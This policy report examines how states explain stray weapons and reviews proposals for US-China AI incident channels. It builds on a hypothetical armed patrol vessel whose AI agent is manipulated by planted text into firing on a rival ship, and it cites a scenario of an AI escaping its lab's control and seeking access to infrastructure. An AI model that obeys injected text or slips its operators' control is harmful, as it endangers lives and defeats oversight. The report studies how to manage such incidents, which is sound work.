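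Ukraine's apology to Lithuania is a good example of a careful notice. On the morning of Sunday 18 October, a drone crashed in the Pasvalys district and damaged a moving car, but the person inside was unharmed. Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026) reported that afternoon that Kyiv had expressed regret, said that Russian electronic warfare "may" have redirected the drone from a target in Russia, and offered to share information to help establish what had happened. This was much better than India's 2022 statement because it came within hours, gave the cause as a possibility, and offered information so that Lithuania didn't have to rely on Kyiv's word. That information could be useful because the drone had entered from the direction of Poland, which is hard to explain as a simple drift across the Russian border.

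### What did the blame on Russian interference rest on?

Finland and the Baltic states could check much of the Ukrainian account themselves. They could identify the drones from wreckage and compare the times of the flights with those of Ukrainian attacks that Russian officials had also reported. Estonia's air force commander described one such night to the public broadcaster, as quoted by Myronyshena (2026) in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*. At about two in the morning on 1 September, Estonia detected around a dozen drones near its border during a large Ukrainian attack. One headed for the city of Narva but turned back towards Russia before crossing the border. Half an hour later, another entered south-eastern Estonia. Such flights look more like drones going off course than an attack on Estonia.

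But they do not show why the drones went off course. A faulty receiver or a badly planned route could also bring a drone down in the wrong country. Radio measurements from the time of the flight would be better evidence, as would the drone's navigation record if it survived the crash. *NATO fighters shoot down a drone over Latvia* (Karpiak 2026, in Ukrainian) reports that Latvia's armed forces said in August Russian electronic warfare had brought in a drone, which NATO fighters then shot down near the town of Balvi. The armed forces may have had such measurements, but outsiders have little way of judging how strong that evidence was.

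Even if Russia's interference were proven, its purpose would remain unclear. Jamming satellite navigation to protect Ust-Luga may make drones drift into Estonia without anyone in Moscow intending it, while spoofing could in principle let Russia choose where they go. Vaidotas Malinionis, a Lithuanian military specialist, believes that Russia interferes to provoke incidents and pressure its neighbours. Kyiv's word "redirected" could describe either jamming or spoofing. A notice from State A should distinguish between them, because "someone disrupted our vessel's navigation" is a much weaker claim than "someone steered our vessel into your ship".

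Russian officials suggested that the same flights showed the Baltic states were letting Ukraine use their airspace, and the Kremlin's spokesman said on 31 March that Russia would respond to any country that did so. The Baltic governments had to deny this to Russian diplomats and again in a joint statement on 10 April. Governments may therefore have to explain a stray weapon to a state that it did not hit. If State A's vessel fired from near a third country's coast, that country might want its own copy of the notice.

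### Did early notice change the response?

The five incidents with the clearest records compare as follows.

| | First contact | First public explanation | Later finding | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrahMos, 9 March 2022 | No Indian call on record | India, after two days: technical malfunction | August 2022: three officers broke procedure; one disputed this in court | Flight path and wreckage, not the cause |
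| Przewodów, 15 November 2022 | Polish and Ukrainian presidents spoke that evening | Ukraine, the same evening: a Russian missile | September 2023, in the press: a Ukrainian missile | Allied tracking data and debris |
| Drones over Poland, 9–10 September 2025 | Belarusian warning during the night | Belarus, the next day: jamming | Poland: deliberate; Russia disputes this | Radar tracks, wreckage and SIM cards |
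| Kouvola, 29 March 2026 | Ukrainian apology by the next day | Ukraine, by the next day: probable Russian interference | None known on the interference | Type of drone, warhead and timing |
| Pasvalys, 18 October 2026 | Ukrainian apology the same day | Ukraine, the same day: possible Russian interference | Still open when Ukraine apologised | Wreckage and the data that Ukraine offered |

Faster notice was not always followed by a more restrained response. India gave no notice and Pakistan did not retaliate, whereas Belarus warned Poland while the drones were still flying and Poland still called NATO together. Five cases are far too few to measure the effect of early notice, and the governments that gave it differed from India in many other ways.

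The Belarusian warning was useful for a narrower purpose, telling Polish air defence crews what was coming. They could confirm this on radar and use the warning without believing the claim about jamming. A warning from State A to stay away from its vessels could work the same way if it gave their positions, because State B's captains could act on it before anyone had established the cause.

States still had to respond to stray drones after an apology. In May 2026, seven weeks after Kyiv apologized to Finland, a NATO fighter shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that NATO scrambled jets again when at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states on the night before 11 November. One of the warnings to take shelter covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000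 people. The Baltic governments broadly accepted that Ukraine did not mean to hit them, but a drone with a warhead is just as dangerous when it arrives by accident. A friendly state can shoot down a stray drone without starting a crisis with its owner. But if State B sank State A's vessel, the two governments might have a second incident to explain before they had settled the first.

### Friends, rivals and a common enemy

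Relations between the states explain much of the difference, but not all of it. Poland dismissed a claim by Russia's ally that jamming was to blame, while Finland and the Baltic states accepted a similar claim from Ukraine. Some of that may be bias, but the facts also differed. Ukraine had a known target just across the border from several of the 2026 crashes, while no comparable target explained a drone near Gdańsk. Poland also accepted evidence against a friendly state within a day at Przewodów.

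Sensors and wreckage could show what a weapon was and roughly where it had come from, and governments generally accepted that evidence. To learn why the weapon had gone astray, they had to rely more on the owner's word, and this is where the relationship between the two states seems to have mattered most. Finland was willing to rely on Ukraine's word, but Pakistan's national security adviser responded to India's statement by writing that it was "hard to believe anything this Indian government says".

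Like India, State A would be explaining itself to a rival, and like Ukraine, it would be blaming someone else's interference. None of the five cases shows a rival accepting that an enemy's interference caused the harm. The nearest attempt, the Belarusian one, failed. The countries Ukraine apologised to already regarded Russia as a threat, so they lost nothing by blaming it. State A, however, might have to blame one of State B's allies, or State B's own intelligence service.

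## What has been proposed for AI incidents between rivals?

Since 2021, researchers, most of them American, have proposed several ways for rival governments to tell each other about accidents with autonomous weapons and other AI systems. Some want rules for militaries that operate uncrewed ships and aircraft, and others want a communication channel for AI incidents in general. Most of these researchers were thinking of malfunctions, but State A could still use many of their ideas for its patrol vessel. Under the most detailed plan for a notification channel, however, State A would have to use a different channel once it blamed another government for the manipulation.

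### Rules for what a rival can see

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They worried that a state might not know whether a shot from a rival's autonomous system was a deliberate signal or an accident. The operators may also be unable to recall the system, because one reason to make it autonomous is to let it keep operating without a communications link.

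Horowitz and Scharre's proposed agreement would build on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, with rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near another state's forces. Militaries would share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult each other directly when questions came up, perhaps over a hotline for incidents in progress. State B could therefore hear about the patrol vessel before it arrived. After the shot, State A would have to rely on the consultations, and Horowitz and Scharre don't specify what it would have to tell State B.

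Horowitz and Scharre's rules, like those of 1972, would govern conduct that another state can see. The two also drew on prize law, which for centuries governed which ships warships and privateers could attack and how they had to treat the crews. A captain at sea was beyond his government's reach, much as an autonomous vessel may be. But submarines in the First World War could not follow prize law without surfacing and putting themselves in danger, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Horowitz and Scharre therefore look for rules that each side has its own reasons to keep.

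One proposal is for each government to promise that its autonomous vessels will fire only if fired on first. If every government did this, no machine should start a fight. But a manipulated agent could break the promise while following its instructions perfectly. If someone made a vessel's sensors falsely show incoming fire, it would shoot at a ship that had done nothing.

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking vessels with paint, lights or a radio broadcast to show how autonomous they are. They admit a state could lie about this and that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own systems. For State B, an honest mark would only make a later claim of manipulation possible.

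Lauren Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, is more concerned with what happens after an accident. She wants a framework that guides the states involved and offers them a way out of a conflict neither wants, along with a baseline for who is responsible. That baseline could greatly affect when a state gives notice. If State A had already agreed to answer for whatever its vessels do, it could apologise and offer compensation on the first day, without waiting to learn whether the cause was planted text or a software fault.

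Horowitz returned to the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), after two years at the Pentagon in a job that covered emerging military technology. He argues for an agreement on autonomous systems, but he thinks it would work best in peacetime and that the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. He also points out how hard it is to convince anyone that a software failure was an accident. He hopes that states which have shared information about their systems beforehand will find each other's explanations easier to believe. But this information might reveal what a system can do, or help a rival make its own AI more reliable.

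### A signal that a vessel has "gone rogue"

In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, looked for places in existing US-China rules where such provisions could go. He found that a 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air appears to define its terms in a way that excludes uncrewed warships. It has guidance for commanders against shining lasers at people, but none on blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming its control link. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which navies around the western Pacific use, also leaves out uncrewed vessels.

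The gap has already mattered once, in an incident with Russia. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. According to Shugart, this behaviour would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had had a crew. Some general rules of seafaring also fit uncrewed vessels poorly. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* points out that such vessels cannot meet a requirement to keep lookouts on duty. Almost two years later, Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, still saw friction between uncrewed vessels and maritime law, and thought it might contribute to unpredictable escalation.

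Shugart suggests that the United States could start by declaring that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed vessels and aircraft. It could then negotiate small amendments with China, and later a fuller agreement. Under that agreement, both sides would avoid blinding each other's navigation sensors and control systems. State B would have broken this rule if it had jammed the patrol vessel, but the wording would be harder to apply to planted text.

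It would also include a way to tell the other side that an uncrewed platform has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. State A could use this part of the proposals fastest, because it wouldn't have to know why the vessel fired. The international collision rules already have a signal for a ship that is "not under command" and can't get out of the way of others, which at night is two red lights, one above the other. But a vessel with a manipulated agent may still steer well, so State B's captains would need a different warning, to stay out of range of its gun.

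The signal could come from the vessel or from shore. A manipulated agent may not detect the manipulation, so the vessel would need a separate monitor that the agent cannot switch off. Operators ashore are probably a better source, because they can still reach State B by another line even if they have lost their link to the vessel.

State B couldn't check the signal directly. Shugart's full report for CNAS says that outsiders can't readily verify, among other things, whether an uncrewed system is under remote control or what rules for opening fire its programmers gave it. They can verify its position, movements and sometimes its weapons. Under the 2014 memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without explicit consent. State A could make its claim more believable by giving that consent in the same message, or by inviting State B to disable the vessel. Either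 offer would put an expensive ship and its secrets at risk, and a government that had ordered the attack would be less likely to take that risk.

Under Shugart's plan, either side could exempt its uncrewed systems from every rule except a ban on carrying nuclear weapons, at any time and for as long as it liked. That makes the agreement easier to sign, but it also means State A might have suspended its duty to signal a loss of control shortly before it lost control of its vessel.

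### An exercise set in the Spratly Islands

In 2023, CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, tested a draft of Shugart's ideas in a tabletop exercise, in which experts talk through an imaginary crisis. A participant described the day in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, had given CNAS $100,000 for the project and recommended another $100,000 from a second fund.

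The exercise was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands, in the South China Sea, and the United States had sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems in the air and at sea, and war seemed close. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution ran the session, and the players considered in groups how the crisis might unfold depending on which confidence-building measures China and the United States had adopted beforehand.

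Shugart concluded that these measures may do little in a full-blown crisis. A government under pressure may want to ram or shoot down a drone because this makes a point without killing anyone, and the other side can let it pass without retaliating. He calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. Rules that protect drones would remove that option, so leaders might set the rules aside when tension is highest.

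The players still thought that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules, even if China refused or cheated. American machines would then at least not add to the confusion. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little by adopting the rules, because it would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway.

The result is one group's judgement after one session, and Founders Pledge's list of participants includes no Chinese officials. It also applies more to rules of conduct than to notices. A government that has decided to ram drones has no use for a rule against ramming, but it may still badly want to know whether a shot at its own ship was deliberate, especially in a crisis, when a wrong guess could start a war. The half-rung might even help after the patrol vessel fires, because State B could sink the vessel in reply without killing anyone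 from State A.

### From a hotline to a civilian channel

Ruhl's 2024 proposal for an AI incidents hotline is broader than any of these, because it covers civilian AI as well as weapons. The United States and China could open a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. A state could also call about a system it doesn't own. In one of Ruhl's scenarios, China learns that a laboratory in a third country has lost control of an advanced AI, which is making money on the stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China might want to alert Washington within minutes.

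Ruhl proposes an AI Incidents Measures Agreement, modelled on the accidents agreement of 1971. It could require each side to notify the other of large training runs, in which a company builds a new model, and of new AI-enabled military systems. The 1971 agreement also includes a duty to report signs of interference with missile warning systems, which Ruhl does not take up but which is more useful to State A. One added sentence could extend that duty to armed AI agents. State A would then have to report the planted text as soon as it found signs of it, whoever was responsible.

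The most detailed plan for a channel comes from Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. They published it as provisional recommendations after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The United States and China would each name civilian agencies to send and receive voluntary notices about urgent AI incidents. The agencies would also use the channel for routine exchanges, to keep staff on both sides in practice.

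Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused. The event must endanger life or property badly enough to need "an urgent large-scale response", so a gradual decline in a model's performance doesn't qualify. A notice would contain technical facts, preferably on a standard template. They suggest borrowing categories from existing databases of AI accidents.

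The agencies would use a three-tier framework to decide when and how to use the channel. It draws on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The group's slides for the NIST workshop *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describe information sharing as a continuous exchange that helps everyone prevent accidents, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body. Karson and Koh prefer the word "notification" because "reporting" sounds like something a regulator demands. They concede that neither country yet has a good system for collecting reports at home, which is a serious weakness because a government can't pass on an incident it hasn't been told about.

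Karson Elmgren also wrote *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* with Godek. It proposes regular talks in which the two governments would agree on definitions, share information routinely, draw up procedures for notices, and review incidents afterwards. Military and non-military subgroups would include technical officials and people from industry. The company that supplied the patrol vessel's model could therefore take part when the two sides discussed what went wrong.

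They model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, citing it as evidence that the United States and China can keep talking if meetings are regular and the subject is narrow. The precedent is mixed, because China has cancelled those talks in protest before.

Other American writers have asked for less. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for a modest exchange of technical best practices, without a negotiated deal or discussion of export controls. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* backs a suggestion by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution that the two governments open official channels and share limited information about AI accidents and misuse. Neither proposal would give State A a format for its message.

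These plans come from a small, connected group of people. Scharre helped lead the discussion of Shugart's draft, Ruhl manages the fund that paid for Shugart's study, and Elmgren co-wrote both IAPS proposals. Their agreement that a channel would be useful is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent publications would be.

### What has come from China and the United Nations?

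The most specific Chinese support came from Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's armed forces. According to Horowitz and Scharre, he argued in February 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 naval agreement as an example.

Official statements are more general. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection by the American AI safety institute MIRI, quotes President Xi Jinping calling in 2026 for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Karson and Koh report that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Xi's call and the plan both suggest that Beijing takes AI accidents seriously at home, but neither specifies what it would tell a rival or when.

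If a notice invites State B to check its contents, the two states may also view verification differently. CNAS reports that China tends to want trust before it agrees to verification, while Western governments usually hope verification will create trust. Chinese officials also tend to suspect that inspections favour the stronger side.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has also run a tabletop exercise. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) uses it to examine how militaries buy and use AI for electronic warfare, drone swarms and advice to commanders, and how they might respond to incidents and manage a crisis.

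### Where would a hijacked vessel fit?

The main proposals would treat the patrol vessel as follows.

| | What triggers a message | Who sends it | What it contains | Would it cover the vessel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement, 2021 | A deployment in a disputed area, or a question about a system's behaviour | Militaries | Information about the deployment; nothing fixed after an incident | Yes, through consultations |
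| Rules for uncrewed systems, 2024 | Loss of effective control | The military that operates the system | A statement that the system is out of control | Yes, unless a side has suspended the rules |
| AI incidents hotline, 2024 | Accidents or strange behaviour by any AI system | Leaders or militaries | Nothing fixed | Yes |
| Civilian notification channel, 2026 | A malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Civilian agencies | Technical facts, without attribution | Perhaps, until someone blames a state |
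| Risk and Incident Dialogue, 2026 | For the dialogue to settle | For the dialogue to settle | For the dialogue to settle | Probably, through its military side |

The proposals that would clearly cover the vessel give the least guidance on what State A should write. The civilian channel is meant to have a template, but the vessel fits it badly.

State A has a fair case on the definition alone, because its agent was compromised and the shot endangered lives. One shot at one ship might not seem to need a large-scale response, although a risk of war surely should count. Karson and Koh don't rule out military systems either, but their limit on scope is a problem for State A's case. They want the channel to address dangers that both governments share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, and misuse by criminals or terrorists. They want other mechanisms to handle "clearly adversarial, state-attributed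 incidents", and they don't want anyone to use the channel to argue about attribution or exchange intelligence.

State A could probably get its notice through in the first hours, because it would not yet know who planted the text and could report a compromised system without naming a culprit. If its investigators traced the text to a third state three days later, the incident would become adversarial and attributed to a state, so State A would have to move the conversation to another line to report this finding. If they traced it to State B's own intelligence service, State A would be accusing the government it was notifying.

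State B might invoke the limit much sooner. As far as its sailors can tell, a State A warship has attacked them, so the incident looks adversarial and is easy to attribute. It belongs in the channel only if State A did not intend the attack, and State A is sending the notice to persuade State B that the attack was unintended.

Karson and Koh give practical reasons for this limit. They expect that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly the same danger and benefit about equally from the channel, and an accusation against either would upset that balance. They also want to keep the channel clear of the political disputes that have stopped communication on older ones, which should be easier if it carries only technical information.

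These are good reasons when the incident is a stolen model or a runaway program that threatens both countries. They are less convincing for the vessel, because hostile acts can still be part of the crisis even if the channel excludes them. A change of wording might be enough. The two sides could agree that manipulation is a technical fact, which a state may report without naming anyone. They could also agree to keep exchanging facts about an incident after one of them has named a culprit, and to argue about blame elsewhere.

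### Should diplomats or officers run the line?

Karson and Koh want civilian hosts, which they consider less exposed to politics. They suggest the State Department for the American side, which already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests new models for the leading AI companies, would supply the technical knowledge. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and is close to the top leadership. Either Chinese body could be the lead host, and choosing the Cyberspace Administration would put American and Chinese engineers in contact faster.

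This arrangement would be good at judging whether planted text could have fooled the model but much worse at stopping the vessel, because State A's navy would have the agent's log, the off switch and the list of sister ships with the same software. The warning also has to reach State B's captains. If State A and State B were the United States and China, a notice from an American fleet would have to pass through the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry before it reached the Chinese navy, which does not take orders from that ministry.

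Horowitz and Scharre give two more reasons for favouring direct talks between militaries. Officers can ask about a particular vessel and get an answer, and they are under less pressure to look tough in private. They acknowledge that such talks are hardest to hold when the sides need them most. Godek and Elmgren would adapt the existing defence communication lines, including the Defense Telephone Link, to deal with military AI "in the physical world", which would include a patrol vessel. It's less clear how they would handle a military agent that deletes files on a rival's network, although they want cybersecurity specialists in the military subgroup.

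Choosing one kind of host would still leave too many offices involved. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support for cooperation achieves little, and "produces a channel rather than a process", unless they have agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on what they learn.

For the patrol vessel, the military route seems better for the first message and the civilian route for the evidence. State A's duty officer could warn State B's navy within minutes to keep clear, and CAISI or its equivalent could send the planted text and software details once somebody had examined them. The risk reduction centre is a precedent for combining the two routes, since its American director comes from the State Department and the deputy is a serving senior officer. In an AI version of the centre, Karson and Koh would give the deputy's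 job to someone from CAISI. It would make sense to keep a military officer on the staff as well, for incidents involving weapons.

After Washington and Beijing agreed on their channel in September 2026, IAPS published a memo on the practical details. *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification* recommends a standard text template, describes who should receive a notice and gives examples of incidents that should prompt one.

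## What did the United States and China agree in 2026?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Each government published a single sentence about it, and neither defined an incident or explained what either side must do after one. By early December there was no public sign that the channel was working. The two militaries had also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, but they do not appear to have signed it. That memorandum might suit a case like the patrol vessel better than the AI channel would.

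### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and called them "constructive", China Daily reported. The Americans had come to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), had come to get export controls lifted. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official talks on AI lapsed for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found the lapse remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

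The idea of an emergency channel came up again in May 2026, before President Trump's visit to Beijing. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), officials said the two sides had quietly discussed it because Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, had alarmed both governments. A senior American official said the form of the channel was "yet to be determined". Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said that during the visit the presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. His remarks, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), did not mention a channel.

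At trade talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more definite proposal, that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty, and that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Chinese officials did not say at the time whether they would accept. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry described the exchange as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

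### One sentence about the channel

The White House released its account of Xi's state visit late on 25 September, and China's foreign ministry released its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the American wording. The Chinese wording below comes from the ministry's official English version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

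| | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

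The obvious difference is the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese ministry kept "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, which would exclude the agent on a patrol vessel. The White House evidently means AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. Agreeing on one term would still be worthwhile, because an American official who did not want to explain a stray weapon could argue that no super intelligence was involved.

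The White House described the dialogue as already established, but both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish the channel, so the channel was still a plan. They called it a "communication" channel and did not promise to notify each other of anything. The 1963 hotline memorandum did not list occasions for use either, but it specified the equipment and the route, and Washington and Beijing published no comparable details for the new channel.

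China's foreign ministry sounded unenthusiastic afterwards. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked whether China was changing its position, since it had long favoured broad multilateral rules and the new arrangement looked more like the narrow warning system that Washington wanted. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to the Russian agency Sputnik. He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States as part of building a stable relationship between the two countries, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. He did not describe how the incident channel would work.

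### The memorandum between the militaries

The AI channel appears in the seventh of eight numbered items on the Chinese list of outcomes. After the numbered items, the ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum is a separate undertaking by different organisations, and the text does not connect it with AI.

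The two militaries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, at the fourth meeting of their working group on the subject. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. According to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), they discussed ways to communicate quickly and additional channels. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), they exchanged views on avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither side mentioned signing anything, and neither seems to have announced a signing by early December.

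If State A and State B were the United States and China, a military line would suit State A's first message best, but the drafters would have to include uncrewed vessels deliberately. The 2014 memorandum appears to leave them out, and the new one could easily do the same if it reuses the old definitions.

In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, interpreted the military talks and crisis mechanisms as a sign that the governments wanted stability to depend less on the two presidents. The article also noted that the Chinese statement gave few details. Wang's reading of the September plans is reasonable, but the memorandum is unsigned and has not yet reduced that dependence.

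### Bessent in New York, Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the American aims on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also repeated that they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. The Chinese summary of the September agreement does not cover testing or human judgement.

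Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) describes a warm meeting despite new friction over American restrictions on AI chips.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, relies solely on his account and quotes no Chinese official on the point and no agreed text. The lack of a text is a serious weakness because such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

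Bessent also described its scope in two ways, first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions". One shot from a patrol vessel might not be a major action. It is also unclear how much a human has to do. An officer who approved the patrol that morning was involved in some sense. So was an officer who accepted a target that a manipulated agent had recommended, but that officer's involvement would not have prevented the attack.

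A promise by the two presidents that a human would always be involved could make State A's notice harder to send. To show that it did not intend the attack, State A would want to say that no human had ordered the vessel to fire, but it would then also be admitting that it had broken the promise.

### Did the November talks happen?

It is not clear whether the dialogue took place. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, a ministry spokesperson, referred the question to the responsible department without naming it, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. By 17 November neither government had announced a date. A week later, Caixin, a Chinese business publication, ran an article by Gilad Abiri with a photo caption that still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. No report of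 a separate meeting seems to have appeared by early December.

Washington may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. Caixin's editors did not count it as the exchange five days later. Officials may also have met without publicity, or discussed AI at a meeting about something else, as they did in September.

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the channel on 12 November as still in development, and neither government appears to have announced an office, a test or a first message since. This does not prove the channel has failed, because governments do not always publicise such lines and only ten weeks had passed since the summit. The 1963 hotline went into service about ten weeks after the agreement was signed, but its negotiators had done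 the technical work before signing, whereas in 2026 most of that work came after the announcement.

### What would have to go into the rules

People connected with the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the text was thin partly because the negotiators ran out of time, and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November. The account's commentary, carried by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, is the most detailed Chinese view of the channel. It calls for the two governments to agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control, and then to decide which incidents a government must report, how soon, and with what information. It also calls for consequences when a government fails to report.

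That last demand is surprisingly strict, since even Karson and Koh want only voluntary notices. The commentary suggests that at least some people close to the Chinese side would want more than a line that either government may ignore, though a commentary is not a negotiating position.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out the day after the summit that nobody outside the talks knew which incidents would justify using the channel. Bessent's September proposal set a rough threshold, an event that affects national security, and in November he spoke of "serious" incidents. A shot at another state's warship meets either standard. It is less clear whether State A should report that the agent aimed the gun without firing, or that engineers found planted text that the agent had ignored. Reporting such near misses would be much less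 embarrassing than reporting an attack, and it would give both sides practice using the channel.

Christopher LaRoche criticised the missing threshold in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, citing Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. As EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* summarises his argument, the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one, so one of them could mistake a technical event for an attack. The second gap matters more in the patrol vessel case. After the vessel fired, State A would probably know it should say something, but State B would have no agreed procedure for handling the message, and its commanders might reasonably keep preparing to retaliate while its diplomats read it.

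Neither government has said how quickly the recipient of a notice must answer. Bessent wanted each side to notify the other swiftly, but that applies only to the sender. The recipient's delay could be the larger problem, because the existing Defense Telephone Link gives the recipient 24 hours to accept or refuse a crisis call. The governments have also not said whether the sender must disarm the system, preserve its records or send a second notice when it learns more.

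Staffing is another gap. In 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. In 2026 the Treasury took the lead, and China's commerce ministry placed the first exchange within the trade talks. Finance and trade officials can reach senior leaders, but they do not command ships or examine AI models. If they also run the channel, a tariff dispute could interrupt it, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

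Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. They published the article on 25 September, when the summit seemed to have ended without a formal AI agreement. The agreement that came that night does not weaken their case, because one exchange in September and perhaps one in November are hardly regular talks. Kyle Chan of Brookings favours starting with limited exchanges of information but warns that distrust could hinder even these, according to EconoTimes. Small exchanges would show whether messages reach the right people, but they would reveal much less about whether either side would hand over evidence about a weapon.

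### Would it cover a manipulated military agent?

The published sentences do not exclude military systems, and Bessent's original phrase about national security events would be an odd choice for a purely civilian channel. But most public discussion has been about companies' models. Bessent talked about testing models before release, Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, and Yuyuan Tantian's examples were models that go out of control or escape. The Chinese ministry also put the military memorandum in a separate paragraph, so Chinese officials could argue that a warship's gun is a matter for the militaries, whatever software controls it.

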